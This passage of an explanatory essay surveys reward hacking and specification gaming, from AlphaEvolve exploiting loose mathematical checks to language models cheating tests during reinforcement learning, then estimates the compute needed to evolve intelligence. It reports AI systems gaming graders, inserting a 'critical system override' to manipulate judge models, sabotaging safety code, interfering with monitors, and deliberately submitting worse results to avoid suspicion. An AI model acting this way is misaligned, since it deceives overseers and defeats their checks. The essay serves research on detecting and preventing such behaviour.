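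Later systems changed how agents are selected and how much of their own code they can rewrite. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. An agent with a modest score can still be favored if its descendants perform well. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not change the rules for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a later system, Hyperagents, made the procedure for modifying agents editable too. As agents become able to rewrite more code, designers have to take more care to keep the scoring outside what agents can change.

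### AlphaEvolve and its loose checks

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known answer for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas the team, often working outside its specialities, needed a day or two.

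One of the problems is to choose as many points as possible from a 64-by-64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found a set of 110 and suspected that 112 was possible, but months of attempts had failed. Georgiev's team told AlphaEvolve that the best sets were probably nearly symmetrical, and after a few days it found a set of 112.

AlphaEvolve was also very good at finding weaknesses in the checks. Tao describes a search for a polygon in which every corner is the same distance from four other corners. Computers usually round numbers, so the first version of the check accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny margin. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners so close together that their distances differed by less than this margin. The published version divides the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side. If that side is a thousandth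 of the polygon's width, the error counts a million times over, so crowding the corners together no longer helps. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner was the same distance from three others, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but none in which every corner was the same distance from four.

A subtler mistake appeared in a problem about finding the smallest number of triangles a network can contain for a given number of connections. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each plotted as one point on a chart of triangles against connections. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and gave better scores for smaller areas under them. AlphaEvolve soon achieved an area smaller than the theoretical minimum.

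The true boundary on this chart is a row of arches, and a straight line between two points on an arch passes below it, through combinations that no network can have. AlphaEvolve had spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the arches as possible. Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with ones based on a proven inequality, which never fall below the true boundary, and AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct curve. They had spotted the error because another mathematician had already proved the right answer, and on an open problem they could have mistaken the impossible score for a discovery.

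### Stricter checks

Tao's remedy is to replace rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit that are certain to contain the true value. If any uncertainty remains, the evaluator assumes the worst case.

The team took this approach to the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. A program that checked the sofa only at certain moments might miss it passing through a wall in between, so the evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. In a three-dimensional version with two turns, AlphaEvolve found a sofa with an estimated volume of 1.84, and the evaluator could prove that at least 1.81 of this stayed inside the corridor. Even the lower figure is above the estimated volume of the larger earlier candidate, which was 1.77.

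The team also obtained proofs for some results. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known three-dimensional construction of a Kakeya set, a set of points in a finite space that contains a line in every direction. The AI system Deep Think then proved that the construction worked for infinitely many cases, and another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

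Exact verification works so well here because the check can be identical to the goal, which leaves a program no way to pass without solving the problem. To confirm the set of 112 grid points, a computer compares the squared distances, which are whole numbers, within all 227,920 groups of three points. If no group forms an isosceles triangle, the set is a solution, however strange the program that found it.

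This has made evolutionary search useful for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) used AlphaEvolve to find and verify structures that strengthen known limits on how well computers can approximate the answers to certain problems. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in May that AlphaEvolve had helped solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable.

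### What exact checking leaves out

An exact check confirms that an answer meets the stated conditions, but the designer must still choose the right conditions. In a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaEvolve had to cover an n-by-n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving one square uncovered in every row and column. The team prompted it for a method that worked for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that were perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares, but when the team ran one on other sizes, its results were inconsistent. Every tiling the evaluator had accepted was valid, but the tests did not distinguish the intended goal from a narrower one, as with the coin in CoinRun.

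A correct answer can also mislead, as in one problem about how certain sets of numbers behave as they grow without limit. AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better than the expected value, but the mathematicians concluded that the advantage came from the sets being relatively small and would disappear in larger ones.

Most software has no complete specification. A kernel can pass every test and still give the wrong output on an untested input. The gap between test results and intended behavior is wider for a coding agent, because solving benchmark problems is only a proxy for being useful to its users.

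Designers often ask another language model to judge results when no program can check the goal. Georgiev and colleagues used language models in a similar way in a logic puzzle, where three guards with different rules about lying stand in front of doors that hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. AlphaEvolve had to write the questions, and cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy that should have earned $110 every time, but the strategy averaged only $83 because the guards misunderstood the complicated questions.

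Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then began to produce questions with instructions for the guards to disregard their roles. The final version, which included a "critical system override" and an order to tell the truth, earned the full $110. Manipulating the models in the test thus earned a higher reward than solving the puzzle.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar problem in ACES, a system built by Pourcel and colleagues to produce varied programming puzzles. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each one required, so that the system could fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills. In a run that began with only three puzzles, the first model started adding comments listing skills the code didn't use, and the second model included those skills in its labels. The archive filled up with puzzles that only appeared to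 be diverse. Pourcel's team then removed the comments before labelling, so the second model had to label the puzzles from the code alone, though the labels' accuracy still depended on how well it interpreted the code.

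## Language models trained in environments that could be cheated

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, which changes the models' weights, whereas systems such as AlphaEvolve keep the weights fixed. An automatic grader scores the model's attempts at a task. If the grader accepts a trick, training reinforces it, and sometimes other behaviour too.

### The task, the tools and the grader

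A training environment for a language model consists of a task, tools and a grader. The task is usually a written instruction with files attached. The tools let the model work on those files, often by running commands in a terminal. The grader, or verifier, is a program or another language model that assigns the result a reward, commonly 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer builds these environments in bulk. The model, Beam, attempted tasks more than 100 million times during four weeks of reinforcement learning. To create many of the tasks, an AI agent took a past change to a real software project, restored the code to its state before the change, and packaged it with a description of the wanted behaviour, a working solution and a set of tests. The tests had to fail on the old code and pass on the changed code.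 Beam was given the description and the old code, wrote its own change, and received a reward if the tests passed.

Passing the tests is a proxy for doing what the description asks. Correct code passes, but an incorrect program may also pass by ending the test run early with the signal for success, or by returning an object that counts as equal to anything the test compares it with. A model may also find the expected answers in a file and print them.

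Whether such tricks spread depends on how well honest work scores. Suppose honest attempts at some hard problems pass 20% of the time, tricks pass 90%, and 5% of attempts use a trick. The average reward is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.235. If attempts multiplied in proportion to their reward, cheating would rise from 5% to about 19% of attempts in one round, by the trait-share rule. Real training algorithms take smaller steps in the same direction.

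If a monitor catches half of the tricks and gives them zero, a trick still earns 0.45 on average, more than twice as much as honest work. The monitor would have to catch more than 78% of tricks for honest work to earn more. On easy problems, where honest work passes 95% of the time, it earns more than tricks even without a monitor. Cheating therefore has the largest advantage on problems that the model can only sometimes solve. Developers want to train on those problems because a model learns little from tasks that it always solves or always fails, and Reflection AI removed both of those kinds.

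### Closing the loopholes before training

Reflection AI ran a series of checks on its terminal tasks. A script containing the reference solution had to earn full reward in all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero in all five. An adversarial agent with a catalogue of known tricks then tried to earn full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution. Reflection AI discarded every task on which the agent succeeded.

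Tests can also be too strict, which punishes honest work and makes tricks more rewarding by comparison. For the software tasks, one AI judge looked for reasonable solutions that the tests would reject, and where practical it wrote one and ran it. Another judge looked for tests that were too lax. It listed the requirements before looking at the hidden tests, then tried to get an incomplete solution to pass.

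The company also kept the model from tampering with the grading. It ran the submitted code in a separate environment, so changes the model had made to its own environment did not carry over. It deleted the later history of each project, where a model could have looked up the real solution. Another language model inspected each passing submission for cheating, and submissions that had passed by cheating earned no reward. In some early terminal tasks, the agent and the grader had shared an environment, but Reflection AI abandoned this setup because it was too easy to exploit. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the same weakness when its agents could edit the code that recorded their tool use.

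These checks remove only the loopholes that the checkers can find. A model in training makes far more attempts than an adversarial agent, and a trick that turns up once in a million attempts would turn up about 100 times in a run the size of Beam's. Reflection AI therefore kept inspecting suspicious successes during training and used what it found to improve later batches of tasks.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

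MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, tested whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tests also starts to misbehave in other ways. They first taught a pretrained model about several ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through further training on synthetic documents, which are invented texts written like ordinary articles and papers. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in real Anthropic coding environments where those methods worked.

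The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding exercises. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned about how to hide malicious aims in half of its answers. When they had it work on the code of a safety research project, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage the code in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect. It cooperated with fictional malicious actors as well. The coding environments had not directly rewarded any of this other misbehavior.

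Researchers call this kind of spread, from a narrow bad habit to broad misbehaviour, emergent misalignment. After ordinary safety training on conversational requests, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools. CoinRun's varied levels had failed in a similar way when the coin was always in the same place. MacDiarmid and colleagues got better results when they made the safety training more varied or prevented the cheating.

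The researchers supplied knowledge of the tricks, so the experiment tests what happens once a model cheats. It provides little evidence about how soon a model would start cheating without help.

### Why permission changed what the model learned

In another remedy, known as inoculation prompting, the team added a line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

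The tricks and the rewards were the same with and without the extra line, so the difference came from how the task was framed. This is likely because a training update strengthens more than the rewarded action. If a model has learned from human writing that cheating is wrong, rewarding it for cheating may also strengthen a broader pattern of doing wrong to get ahead. When the model has permission, the same action is an example of following instructions.

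*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally for influencing which motivations occur in a model during training. It uses "motivations" to mean features inside the network that mediate behaviour, without implying felt desires. A reward can only reinforce motivations that occur, so a designer can change which ones it reinforces by changing which motivation accompanies a rewarded action, without changing the reward.

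### Weaker results in open models

Other groups have found much less of this misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* followed the Anthropic method closely, using competitive programming problems and models that anyone can download. It added the same loopholes and left out problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try. The models learned to cheat consistently, but wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs. It showed up mostly in two tests, which measured whether a model would interfere with a monitor and whether it would frame a colleague. Even in the strongest cases, average misalignment scores were only about 4 to 12%.

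In 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, using only reinforcement learning and without first telling them that any tricks existed. Both models discovered tricks by themselves, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before using one. One environment had tests that a model could neither overwrite nor anticipate, and the team expected it to require careful reasoning each time. Instead, gpt-oss-120b replaced the program that runs terminal commands with a dummy that always signalled success. Grading in a separate environment, as Reflection AI does, would probably have blocked this.

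Both models also cheated more often in environments they had never seen. But they scored close to zero on the Anthropic study's six tests of wider misbehaviour, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitor, as it had before the training. Redwood's researchers concluded that the models had learned a varied set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, not a new character. In an unfamiliar environment, the models often tried the first exploit that occurred to them and stopped there, even when a little searching would have found an easy way to get full reward.

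The Redwood team also tried the reverse of inoculation by telling the models partway through training, in the strongest terms, that cheating was forbidden and a sign of a broken model. If rewarding a cheat teaches a model to do wrong, this warning should have made the wider misbehaviour worse. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, and the misbehaviour scores did not change. This is only weak evidence against that explanation of why permission helped, because the models never mentioned the warning in their reasoning and may have learned to ignore it.

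Several factors could explain why these results differ from Anthropic's. The synthetic documents may have taught the model to treat cheating as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. But the British team used such documents too and still got inconsistent results. Open models can also become broadly misaligned, as both of Redwood's did after direct training on examples of bad behaviour. Redwood's environments contained many different tricks, which may have encouraged the models to learn them one at a time. Its training may also have been too short or too weak. Cheating can lead to sabotage under some training conditions, but nobody can yet say which conditions matter, because no experiment has varied these factors one by one.

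Anthropic returned to the subject in August 2026 with *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) cite that work in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* for two dangers: reward hacking may generalise to autonomous cyberattacks, and a model trained against an AI judge may use its tools to get round the judge.

### Behaving well for the grader

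A model that has learned a set of tricks differs from one that works out what the grader wants and does that. Researchers call acting on beliefs about what the grader will reward "reward-seeking". It is often confused with reward hacking, and Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses examples to separate the two. The CoastRunners agent was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward. A language model that considers faking its tests, but writes honest code because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the fake, is reward-seeking but not reward hacking.

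Training cannot easily remove this second kind of reward-seeking, because honest code earns the same reward whatever the model's reason for writing it. The model may stop writing honest code when nobody is grading, or when the grader makes mistakes. Ofria's digital organisms avoided removal in a similar way, without any reasoning, by copying themselves slowly only when they received the test's inputs.

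In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried to measure how much a model depends on its beliefs about the grader. They studied snapshots from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training, so these snapshots are not the released o3.

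Some of the models' written reasoning was easy to interpret. When a user asked a snapshot from late in training for a random odd number, a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt isn't a reliable test either, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise that it is being tested. One model in the study chose the user's preference over the grader's and explained that graders would reward this choice.

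The team therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. They wrote synthetic documents in which, for example, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives the measure:

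grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other party prefers its opposite − rate of f when these preferences are swapped

Here f is the feature in question. If one copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the other in 30%, the grader gap is 40 percentage points. Using two copies rules out some simpler explanations. For example, documents about comprehensions might make any model write more of them, but both copies' documents mention comprehensions equally often, so that effect cancels out.

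The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early snapshots to late ones across 14 coding tests and three features of style, whether the other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European regulation. The gaps between pairs of parties that did not include the grader changed comparatively little. If late snapshots were simply better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too.

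### A promise kept only when honesty pays

The same method gave a more worrying result when the model had to choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it could not complete its coding task without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and leaders who wanted honesty. The other set reversed this.

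| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot broke its promise about as often in the 87% condition as it had before reading any documents, so breaking the promise was its usual behaviour. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated this behaviour. A developer who tested only for honesty, in a setting where the model expected honesty to score well, would have seen it keep its word nine times in ten. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same change between early and late training.

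Højmark and colleagues checked their measure on models whose leanings they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version showed the largest gap in favour of the party it had learned to please. They also tested Redwood's two cheating models. Learning to cheat had raised gpt-oss's average grader gap from 33 points to 86. The gap changed far less in Kimi, which had adopted cheating less thoroughly.

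The gpt-oss result helps reconcile the conflicting experiments on cheating. Training in environments that could be cheated made the model much more responsive to graders without making it hostile to people. The same model had shown almost no malice or sabotage in Redwood's tests, so a designer who tested only for hostility would have missed the change.

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as developers use more reinforcement learning, because attending to the grader works in almost any environment, but their evidence for a trend comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied their method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish snapshots from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project for a training course, and Olmo's training differed from o3's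 in too many ways to tell what caused the different results. Still, the result means that reinforcement learning with automatic graders does not always produce a measurable amount of reward-seeking.

*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured a related trait in Olmo, which was how often the model remarked that it might be in a test. Two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, and the version with more training made such remarks roughly twice as often. Before reinforcement learning, training on example answers had raised the rate substantially, and training on pairs of better and worse answers had then lowered it.

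### Predicting which traits will spread

In the experiments so far, researchers learned what a training environment favours by training a model in it and looking at the result. Several researchers want to predict the result from measurements taken beforehand. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to replace qualitative arguments about those pressures with quantities that researchers can measure and compare, and so to identify which pressures make misaligned traits spread.

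Price's equation suggests what such a calculation must contain. Take a simple learning rule that makes each kind of attempt more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. If a share p of attempts shows a trait, one step of training changes that share by

Δp = η × p × (1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀)

Here r₁ is the average reward of attempts with the trait, r₀ is the average reward of attempts without it, and η is the step size. The rest of the right-hand side, p × (1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀), is the covariance between the trait and the reward. Population geneticists use an equation of the same form for two competing variants of a gene.

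To use it, a developer has to sort a sample of attempts by whether they show the trait, then record how common the trait is and the reward each group gets. With the earlier figures for cheating on hard problems, p is 0.05, r₁ is 0.9 and r₀ is 0.2. If η is 0.1, cheating rises by only a third of a percentage point in the first step, but by 1.75 points per step when half of all attempts involve cheating. A trick can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly, so if r₁ is well above r₀, a low rate early in training is weak evidence that the trick will stay rare.

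r₀ also rises during training as the model gets better at honest work, and once it passes 0.9, cheating begins to decline. A forecast that treats both averages as fixed will therefore be inaccurate over a long run, so the developer has to measure them again.

More basically, the equation treats the trait as if nothing else affected it, but in a neural network, an update after one kind of attempt also changes other kinds of behavior. The model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained had no safety research project to sabotage during training, so sabotage was never rewarded, and a calculation based on its reward would have predicted no change. Sabotage rose anyway, because training strengthened something that it shared with cheating. Similarly, Hall's rats became more aggressive when they were bred only for fearlessness. To predict such side effects, a developer would need to know which traits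 are linked inside the network, and nobody can learn that from the reward.

The equation also doesn't predict which of two traits will be favoured when both earn the same reward. For example, honest work earns the same reward whether the model cares about the task or about the grader. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when reward-seeking would win in such cases. A habit suited to one environment earns reward only there, while working out what a grader will reward can earn reward in every environment. More diverse training environments therefore favour reward-seeking in the mathematical model, even if it is very rare at first. If its initial probability falls by some factor, a matching increase in diversity is enough to compensate.

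This prediction is a problem for designers because the variety that Jakobi and the CoinRun researchers used to remove unwanted shortcuts would here select for a shortcut that works everywhere. Redwood's experiment only partly supports the prediction. Its environments contained more kinds of trick than the British ones, and training increased reward-seeking on coding tasks or where the scoring was obvious. But the models did not seek reward in less familiar settings, as they should have if they had developed a general drive for it.

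### Rewarding good conduct and isolating cheats

If training can spread bad traits beyond the tasks that rewarded them, it might spread good ones too. OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh and colleagues, June 2026). The researchers wrote realistic situations in health, education, science, law, engineering and other fields, each of which put pressure on a trait such as honesty, fairness, openness to correction or willingness to admit uncertainty. They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one trained without it, using the same amount of computing. The first model did better on most of more than 50 separate benchmarks of alignment and good conduct.

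In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and their own synthetic situations. A small model, GPT-OSS-20B, improved in fields the training had left out and on general alignment benchmarks. It also became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a harmful character. Two newer models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training material was not good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve.

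A designer would hope to see better benchmark scores, but a reward-seeking model would produce them too. If it learned during training that graders like honesty, it would be honest wherever it expected a grader. The method of Højmark and colleagues could help distinguish such a model from one that is honest for other reasons. A developer could train copies of the improved model on documents in which the grader dislikes honesty, then count how many of the original's honest answers the copies still give.

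Hu and colleagues explain how the usual response to cheating, detecting and penalising it, can backfire. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of clumsy cheats and 10% of subtle ones, and each cheat earns a reward of 1 if undetected and 0 if caught. Clumsy cheats then earn 0.2 on average and subtle ones 0.9. If honest work earns 0.5, training removes the clumsy cheats and spreads the subtle ones, so the monitor detects less cheating even though the model has got worse.

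Their alternative, GRAFT, trains on detected cheats instead of punishing them. When the monitor flags a cheat, GRAFT confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which the researchers delete after training. In their experiments, deleting these parameters could also remove cheats that the monitor had missed. A plausible reason is that the parameters had come to carry a general habit of cheating that the missed cheats depended on. So far, the group has tried this only with small models and simple monitors.

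### How much a measured cheating rate reveals

Developers and outside testers now measure cheating before a model is released. Reflection AI, for instance, lists a Reward Hacking Bench from the security company Gray Swan among the outside tests that preceded Beam's release. The measured rate of cheating depends heavily on the tasks. A model that readily cheats on hard problems may not need to cheat on easy ones, and the ranking of two models can reverse when the tests get harder.

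How much reward-seeking a tester finds also depends on what the tester counts. Højmark and colleagues report that, on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 snapshots discussed graders in 30 to 32% of their written records but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. A tester who read only the reasoning would have reported the lower figure. Anthropic instead examined Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. These figures can't be used to rank the two models, because Anthropic's comes from ordinary training and measures awareness rather than action.

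The hardest problem is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. The outputs of newer open models more often mention being tested, and the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that this makes the models look safer than they are. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of the tasks it recognises as tests and 40% of all others. If it recognises 80% of the test tasks, its measured rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%, less than a third of the rate in real use. If a later version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to about 7%, even though the rate in real use is unchanged.

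A tester can check whether a model cheats less when it knows it is being tested by running the same tasks twice and telling the model about the test in only one run. If it cheats less in that run, the lower rate is a poor guide to how often it cheats in real use. The higher rate may also be too low, because the model may have suspected a test without being told. If the two rates are equal, testing may not affect how often the model cheats, or the model may have recognised the test both times.

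Some models also hide their cheating by submitting worse results than they could. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos, where the model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A check for impossibly good results would have missed this.

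After its models were involved in several cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that a model cannot solve without going outside the permitted limits. It has also worked to repair or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour, though it expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models improve.

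## Proposals to evolve general intelligence in simulation

Language models such as Beam learned from human writing before their reinforcement learning began. An older proposal would start without human writing, filling a simulated world with simple programs and letting selection produce general intelligence, as it did on Earth.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued for evolving intelligence in simulation at a conference in New York in 2009. According to dw2blog's *The leakproof singularity* (2009), Chalmers called programming an intelligence directly "really hard" and said simulated evolution was "where my money is". On the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objected that the talk blurred the distinctions between natural selection, artificial selection and their virtual counterparts. Natural selection has no goal, whereas a breeder chooses one. The designer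 of a simulation can also choose a goal, but has to create the environment as well.

### The argument from our own origins

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument more carefully and treated artificial evolution as one of several possible routes to human-level AI. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without miracles or foresight, so people, who can plan, can probably produce it too, and much faster. Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

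In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments from evolution that need different support. The argument from problem difficulty is that if blind evolution could find intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. This relies on optimism about engineers, which needs support from something other than evolution. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat evolution's search, which can be checked, at least roughly, with arithmetic.

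### Counting evolution's calculations

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons, because a simulation that scores animals on their behaviour has to run their brains. The world has about 10^19 insects. If each had the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, that would make 10^24 neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom multiply by ten to cover all other animals. Fitting a billion years of evolution into a one-year run means running these neurons a billion times faster than life:

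operations per second = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second

The last number depends on how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

| Type of neuron model | Operations per neuron per simulated second | Computer speed needed, in operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
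| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | about 10^40 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end should be 10^34. The error matters for their conclusion that a century of progress would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply speed by about 10^15, bringing the fastest supercomputer to about 10^31 operations per second. That would be just about enough at the published lower end, so their conclusion holds only with the corrected figure.

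But a designer need not repeat all of evolution's work. Computers run on electricity, so a simulation doesn't have to evolve the chemistry of cells. Much of natural selection also went into contests between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Even where intelligence helped an animal, its drawbacks could outweigh the benefit. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way of telling which.

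One suggested shortcut is to use a smooth series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests. This assumes the designer has tests worth selecting on, and Tryon's rats show that even a very reliable test can select for a very narrow ability.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate, but of total computation rather than speed. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm. If 10^21 such animals were alive at any time and each performed 10,000 operations per second, their brains together performed 10^25 operations per second. About 10^16 seconds have passed since the first neurons evolved, so the total is about 10^41 operations.

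We can compare the two estimates by multiplying Shulman and Bostrom's speeds by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year. With the lower end corrected, their range becomes roughly 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 operations. Cotra's figure is near the bottom of this range because it is based on very little computation per brain. A nematode of the best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), so Cotra allows little more than one operation per synapse per second.

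The largest training run of 2019 used about 10^23 operations, a million trillion times fewer than Cotra's total for evolution. Cotra doubted that evolution was the best guide and considered five other starting points. One was the computation in a single human brain from birth to age 32, about 10^24 operations. On these figures, evolving the human brain took 10^17 times as much computation as one brain uses in growing up. A method that doesn't start from nothing could therefore need far less computation.

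### The cost of simulating the world

Neither estimate includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Evolution on Earth took place in a physical world that already existed, but a simulation has to compute whatever its creatures see, touch and eat.

Shulman and Bostrom say that simulating a world down to its smallest particles would be infeasible. They think a much simpler world, built to favour abstract reasoning, would probably work better than a copy of nature. Putting the evolving programs into robots would provide real physics, but the robots could run no faster than real time, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years. Cotra argues that supplying text and images takes almost no computation, and that running a video game takes roughly as much as running the agent that plays it.

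If simulating the environment used as much compute as the brains in Cotra's estimate, 10^25 operations per second, that would provide about 2 × 10^10 operations per second for each square metre of the Earth's surface, which might support reasonably detailed game physics. Shared among 10^21 worms, however, it is only 10,000 operations per second per worm, which has to cover the soil, the bacteria and every chemical trace the worm can detect. The environment's compute, which the estimate omits, could therefore be minor or exceed everything in the estimate, depending on how finely the environment must respond to its smallest inhabitants. Experiments with richer simulated worlds don't settle this, since they evolved better foragers and walkers but nothing close to general intelligence.

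### Why our existence is weak evidence

A single run might also fail to produce intelligence. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life, everybody who asked how hard it was to evolve would come from a planet where it had. This is an observation-selection effect, in which the need for an observer limits which results can be observed. If evolving intelligence takes that much luck, a designer would have to simulate a vast number of planets, and the estimates above would be far too low.

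Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if tails, a thousand. You know this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who exist. Your existence is no evidence about how the coin landed. But you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms under heads and had only a 1% chance under tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, you also favour possibilities with more observers. Your existence then makes tails 100 times as likely as heads, and your room number shifts the odds back by the same factor, so heads and tails are equally likely.

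Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Under the self-indication assumption, it is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. If easy evolution would produce 10^1000 times as many observers like us as hard evolution, the odds in its favour rise by that factor. Biological evidence that favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one would still leave easy evolution ahead by 10^976 to one. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will distrust a rule that settles a biological question with almost no biological evidence. The same rule implies that anyone who gives any chance to the world containing infinitely many observers like them should be certain that it does.

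### Intelligence in other lineages

Other animals provide better evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. So did crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago. Intelligence had to evolve among our own ancestors for us to be here to observe it, but it did not have to evolve in these other lineages. The fact that it did suggests that, at least on Earth, it is not extraordinarily hard for a fairly clever animal to evolve from one with a primitive nervous system.

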